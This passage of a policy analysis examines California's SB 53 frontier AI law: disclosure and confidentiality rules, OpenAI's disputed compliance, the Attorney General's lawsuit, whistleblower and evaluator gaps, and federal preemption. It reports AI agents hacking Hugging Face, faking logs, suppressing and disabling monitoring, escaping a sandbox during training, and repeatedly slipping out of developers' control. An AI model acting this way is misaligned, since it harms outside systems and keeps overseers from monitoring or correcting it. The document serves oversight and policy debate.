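OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

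OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that it had clarified this in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked such autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

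The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Calvin said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

Anyone can read the framework and form a view on the first question, what it requires. Outsiders are less able to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy, because OpenAI relied partly on its own experts' opinions. The published documents were therefore enough to expose a possible violation but not to prove one.

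The claim that the wording was ambiguous may help OpenAI less than it seems. SB 53's protection for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court could find that OpenAI honestly misread its framework but still broke the law. If the system card changed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI arguably also had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

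The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. California and 15 other states later opened a safety investigation of OpenAI, according to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, a Turkish news report. That investigation and the Attorney General's November lawsuit over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents may be unrelated to GPT-5.3-Codex.

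If OpenAI had instead kept the model for internal use and explained its reading of the framework only in a private summary, the framework would still have been public. But the Midas Project would not have known that a model had reached the high level or that OpenAI was interpreting the safeguards narrowly. An official at OES would have had to notice the problem.

### Candour and public pressure

California's legislators accepted arguments for both publication and confidentiality. They found that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, and that developers' voluntary reporting had been inconsistent and insufficient. In the same act, they made the internal-use summaries confidential.

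Press coverage of the August Risk Report supports the view that companies will be more candid in private. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its bioweapon filters had failed, and The Next Web put the failure in a headline. The same article noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that kept quiet about the same problem would have avoided the bad publicity, so voluntary publication can put the more open company at a disadvantage. A law requiring every large developer to publish the same kinds of information would reduce that disadvantage.

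But publication also warns other developers. Anthropic said it disclosed these failures partly to prompt them to check for similar gaps. If it had told only OES, officials might have been unable to pass the warning on, because SB 53 does not clearly let them share the summaries.

Publishing figures also lets outsiders question them. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked which models and what period those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been no other incidents. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that by October the company was describing unauthorised access by four models.

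Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its planned stock market listing. In it, the company warned that its monitoring does not cover every internal deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Investors can sue over material omissions from such a document, which gives a company a strong reason to disclose its weaknesses. The warning is frank but general, and a safety regulator would want to know which deployments are not monitored.

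Few outsiders have seen both the public and private versions of a report, so it is hard to test whether companies are more candid in private. METR has seen both versions of an Anthropic report and agreed with the public conclusion that the risk was low, so Anthropic does not seem to have kept a much more alarming conclusion for the private version. This is weak evidence about other developers, because Anthropic chose to give METR access and knew that it would publish a review.

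### A full report with a redacted copy

Secrecy is easier to justify for parts of a report than for all of it. A company could therefore send the regulator a full report and publish the same text with the sensitive passages redacted. The EU Code comes close to this, but the public gets a summary that need not show where anything was left out. The words "Appendix redacted" in Anthropic's February table of contents revealed very little, but a journalist or legislator who saw them could ask what the appendix contained and why it was withheld.

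California could adopt this approach by requiring companies to send OES their full internal-use assessments, along with a public copy redacted under SB 53's existing rules. In 2025, legislators dropped a plan to publish those assessments, but redaction would probably have protected most of what companies had good reason to hide. OES could then follow METR's example and say publicly whether its conclusions depended on redacted material. Even a brief statement from an official who had read both versions would give the public more assurance than it has now.

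Companies might be less frank in a document they had to publish in part, especially if they feared losing a dispute over a redaction. They could leave the most embarrassing findings out of both the public and confidential versions, or avoid writing them down. Preparing a public copy would also take staff time, although Anthropic already prepares one voluntarily.

Legislators would also have to decide who has the final say over redactions. Anthropic had it for METR's reviews, and SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents without the state's approval. Legislators could instead let OES order the release of a passage that a company had no good reason to remove, with time for the company to challenge the order in court first.

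## What authorities can verify and enforce

An official who receives a full, unredacted report still has to decide whether to believe it. SB 53 gives California officials no express right to see the assessments behind a summary. To find out what had gone wrong at OpenAI in 2026, the state had to rely on the company's voluntary disclosures, an outside investigation whose scope OpenAI had limited, and eventually subpoenas and a lawsuit.

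### Four questions about a filing

Officials can ask whether a filing arrived, whether it is complete and true, and whether the risk it describes is acceptable. These are separate questions, since a filing might arrive on time but leave out half of the company's models, or describe every model accurately but reveal an unacceptable risk.

| Question | Evidence an official needs | What California can obtain |
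|---|---|---|
| Did it arrive? | List of companies that owe a summary; their schedules; filing records | OES has the filing records and any schedule a company has chosen, but no register of companies |
| Is it complete? | Inventory of internal models, assessments and incidents | Whatever the company volunteers or the Attorney General can get by subpoena |
| Is it true? | Test results, logs, interviews with staff, outsiders' records | The same, plus tips from employees and from companies that a model has attacked |
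| Is the risk acceptable? | All of the above, expert judgment and a standard for comparison | Some of the evidence, but SB 53 sets no standard |

OES can tell that a summary is missing only if it knows which companies owe one. SB 53 does not require companies to register, nor does it expressly let OES demand their revenue and computing figures, and a privately held company might publish neither. From January, OES will at least be able to compare its records with New York's public list.

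Checking whether a summary is complete requires some idea of what the company could have reported. OES cannot demand an inventory, but it can compare the summary with what outsiders have found. Suppose a company reports 40 incidents, and researchers who have not seen its list discover ten. If eight of the ten are on the list, the company has probably reported about 80 percent of its incidents, which would put the total at about 50. The real total could be higher, because the incidents that outsiders can see are also the ones a company is most likely to notice. Both lists may miss incidents that stayed inside the company's network.

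An official would normally check a company's statement against its records, but AI agents can tamper with those records, as some did in the Hugging Face breach. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

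Records from outside the company are therefore especially useful. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. With these records, outsiders could check parts of OpenAI's account without relying on its logs. They would have no such records if a model sabotaged its developer's own research.

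Even an official with perfect information might be unable to show that a risk was unacceptable. California alleges that on 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on what the agent could have done in two hours and how often agents escape. SB 53 requires companies to describe their own thresholds but doesn't limit the risk they may accept. An official who thought two hours was too long would have no rule to cite unless the company had promised to act faster.

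### What SB 53 punishes

Under the California Legislature's text, a large frontier developer can owe a penalty for four kinds of failure:

- not publishing or sending a compliant version of a document the act requires;
- making a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- not following its own safety framework.

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. The act does not specify how to count violations. If each missing quarterly summary is one violation, a company that sent nothing for a year would face at most $4 million in penalties. That is 0.8 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

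Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. OES cannot fine a company for a missing summary, and a business attacked by a model cannot use the act to sue the developer. The act provides no other remedy for these failures. A court could penalise a company for not sending a summary, but the act does not expressly let the court order the company to write one.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

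Suppose a company tells OES on 30 June that no agent escaped its test environment that quarter, although one of its teams saw agents reach the internet in May. The executive who approved the summary did not know about the escape. Her statement is false, and a court might well consider it material. She was honest, but the statement may not have been reasonable if she never asked the team that ran the tests. The Attorney General would probably need internal messages to show who knew what, and when. The dates in this example resemble OpenAI's, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI sent OES such a statement.

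A court that interpreted "reasonable" generously would give companies a reason to keep their executives uninformed. A stricter interpretation would encourage executives to ask questions before they sign, which is probably the most useful thing the rule could achieve. The act has no similar exception for companies that fail to report an incident or follow their frameworks.

SB 53 does not penalize a company for accepting a risk that most experts would reject, if the company describes the risk accurately and its framework allows it.

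### OES's powers, staff and money

OES can ask a company to explain its summary, but SB 53 does not penalise a company for declining. The act does not let OES inspect premises, demand documents, interview staff or test a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected enforcement to depend partly on the Attorney General's suspicions. But OES has no stated duty to review the summaries, and if it has not read them closely, the Attorney General may have few grounds for suspicion.

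The legislative record for SB 53 lists "Appropriation: NO", meaning the bill set aside no money. OES could still receive funds through the state budget, but it does not appear to have published its staffing or budget for this work. New York will charge the companies it supervises.

In *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that California still needs a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and enough information about serious incidents for verification to work. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would make verification harder because a company's most important models might change faster than officials could examine them.

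They list how detailed safety frameworks should be among the state's early choices. Detail matters for enforcement because a court can more easily decide whether a company broke a specific promise than a vague one. A framework that promised to stop any escaped agent within ten minutes would have given officials a clear test for an incident like the one on 20 September. But SB 53 does not let OES write binding rules on how detailed a framework must be, so for now the state would have to rely on persuasion.

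California may find it hard to hire experts because it is competing for a small group of specialists with the companies it supervises, which can usually pay more. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, for example, one writer has joined OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

Outside organisations could do some of the work. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments will need their own staff and some help from third-party auditors, who could do careful fact-finding after an incident. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that SB 813 gives California until January 2028 to certify independent verification organisations that can test frontier models, and that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. OES would know from certification whom it could trust to examine a model, but it would still need the company's cooperation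 or a legal right of access.

### The investigation OpenAI allowed

METR and the research organisation Redwood Research produced the most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face breach. They could do so because OpenAI gave them access, but OpenAI also limited what they examined. Mission Local reports that their review covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and corrected them.

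Within those limits, the investigation was valuable because it revealed the faked logs, which OpenAI could have kept secret and which are still the best evidence that the breach involved deception. But the investigators could not establish whether OpenAI's account of its warning signs was complete, because the earliest signs fell outside the period they examined. Their agreement also prevented them from judging whether the company's safeguards were good enough. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Mission Local that they had done a good job but that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

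A narrow investigation is at least quick. METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August, six weeks after the attack, and a full inquiry into OpenAI's management would probably have taken longer. If the investigators had insisted on wider terms and OpenAI had refused, outsiders might also have learned nothing.

The Next Web reports that METR's investigation used about $400,000 of access to an OpenAI model, which the company provided free. At the same daily rate, covering the seven weeks from late May to 13 July would have cost about $1.1 million, although quieter weeks might have needed less analysis. An agency repeating this work independently would need a budget for computing as well as staff.

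The model METR used was from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A model that shares the attackers' tendencies might overlook the same things or, in the worst case, conceal what they did. There is no public evidence that this happened, but an official using a similar method should have people check a sample of the results, or repeat the analysis with another developer's model.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

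California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

These older laws let Bonta raise two of the questions that SB 53 handles poorly. The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so he can use it to challenge whether OpenAI's statements were true. He alleges that the company assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it was breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped.

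California is suing OpenAI as a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state is therefore asking a court to decide whether OpenAI's risks were acceptable, a judgment that SB 53 leaves largely to the company.

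The state would also have had difficulty under SB 53's incident-reporting rule, because OES had already told legislators that the breach did not meet the threshold, and OpenAI could have quoted that statement in its defence. A claim about false statements would have had to concern catastrophic risk or OpenAI's compliance with its own framework, and OpenAI could have relied on the good-faith exception. SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law, so it does not prevent the present suit. Bonta could also cite a violation of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice.

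Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. By the time he sued, the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had told the public about no more than a third of the incidents.

OpenAI counted the 80 cases as losses of control, not as confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have had no effect outside the company, and OpenAI may still have been reviewing others. It may not have had to report most of them to OES, because SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable as such only if it kills or injures someone. California got the larger number through an investigation rather than through SB 53, which it had written to collect such information.

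The state says that even then it got little more than the number. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. He says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates his subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates one to October. Both may be right, since the complaint mentions more than one subpoena.

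OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour. He cited its technical report, the independent investigation, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would keep doing so.

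Pusateri also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. That is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. But Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so other cases may follow. No court has ruled on the allegations against OpenAI.

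The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court might count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. An order to improve testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

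The lawsuit could produce better evidence than any filing, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before a trial. But Bonta sued four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and such cases often take years, during which OpenAI's models will change several times.

Other authorities have also had to improvise. Pennsylvania's Attorney General joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI, as his office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have asked the company for key records "to little avail".

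### Employees who come forward

Employees are one of the few sources that can tell the state when a private summary is false. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a covered employee who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a violation or danger.

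If the company retaliates, a covered employee can sue, and the court can order the company to stop while the case continues. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court can also award legal fees to an employee who wins.

But the law defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a company's risk team clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the computing cluster and notices agents using it at night may not. The definition does not mention contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill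 wanted.

California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. That only partly closes the gap, because a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. Suppose the engineer discovers that agents have repeatedly escaped without injuring anyone. If the company has followed its framework and made no false statements, there may be no violation to report, and she would have to risk her job on a lawyer's opinion about whether the law protects her.

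The act also separates the offices that receive tips from the office that holds the summaries, OES. It protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but does not list OES as a recipient. The Attorney General may forward the tip to OES, which could then compare it with the company's summary. It is less clear whether OES may send the summary to the Attorney General, although he could try to subpoena a copy from the company.

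Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates on any investigation and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, withholding a report from any officer or director accused in it. These requirements could help with a problem like OpenAI's in May, when one team saw warning signs that senior staff did not understand, and could make it harder for executives to claim later that they did not know.

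From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual account of the employee reports his office has reviewed, or send one to legislators. If the account includes the number of reports, legislators will have some evidence of whether staff use the protections. But a low number could mean either that companies behave well or that employees are afraid to report.

### Evaluators inside companies

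An outside evaluator working inside a company can check its claims before anything goes wrong, as METR's David Rein did during three weeks at Anthropic. An evaluator who stayed longer could see which models staff use, compare a draft summary with the test results, and ask why an assessment never took place. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May might have recognised what the agents' unauthorised messages meant, or might have missed it, as OpenAI's leaders did.

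At present, a company can choose its evaluators, limit what they examine, and decline to invite them back. Evaluators who work closely with the same staff for months may also become reluctant to criticise them. American bank regulators face some of the same problems with the examiners they place inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government and the banks cannot send them away.

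Evaluators' findings also may not reach the state. SB 53 does not require outside evaluators to tell OES what they find, and its whistleblower protection does not cover evaluators who are not employees of the developer. A confidentiality agreement might therefore deter an evaluator from reporting a false summary that an employee could lawfully report. Companies could fix this without new legislation by agreeing in advance that evaluators may speak to OES and the Attorney General about anything they see. Legislators could require such agreements, as well as a minimum notice period before a company ends an evaluator's access.

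### Federal attempts to displace state law

All of this depends on the state laws remaining in force. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A defence contract that barred a company from describing a model to anyone without a security clearance could therefore stop the company from telling OES about that model. The act does not require the company to tell OES that it has left something out for this reason.

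In July 2025, the US Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law displacing SB 53, and no court appears to have blocked it.

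A federal law could improve verification if it created an agency with inspectors and access to models. It would also spare companies from filing similar reports in several states. But Congress could instead adopt something like SB 53 nationwide and prohibit states from going further. New York could lose its power to write reporting rules, and Illinois could lose its audits before the first one began. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed this approach in 2025, quoting Governor Newsom's remark that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

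Bonta's lawsuit might survive even a broad federal ban on state AI laws if Congress exempted laws that apply to every business, like the ones he relies on. California could then still sue a developer after an attack, but it would no longer receive the regular reports that might warn it of one.
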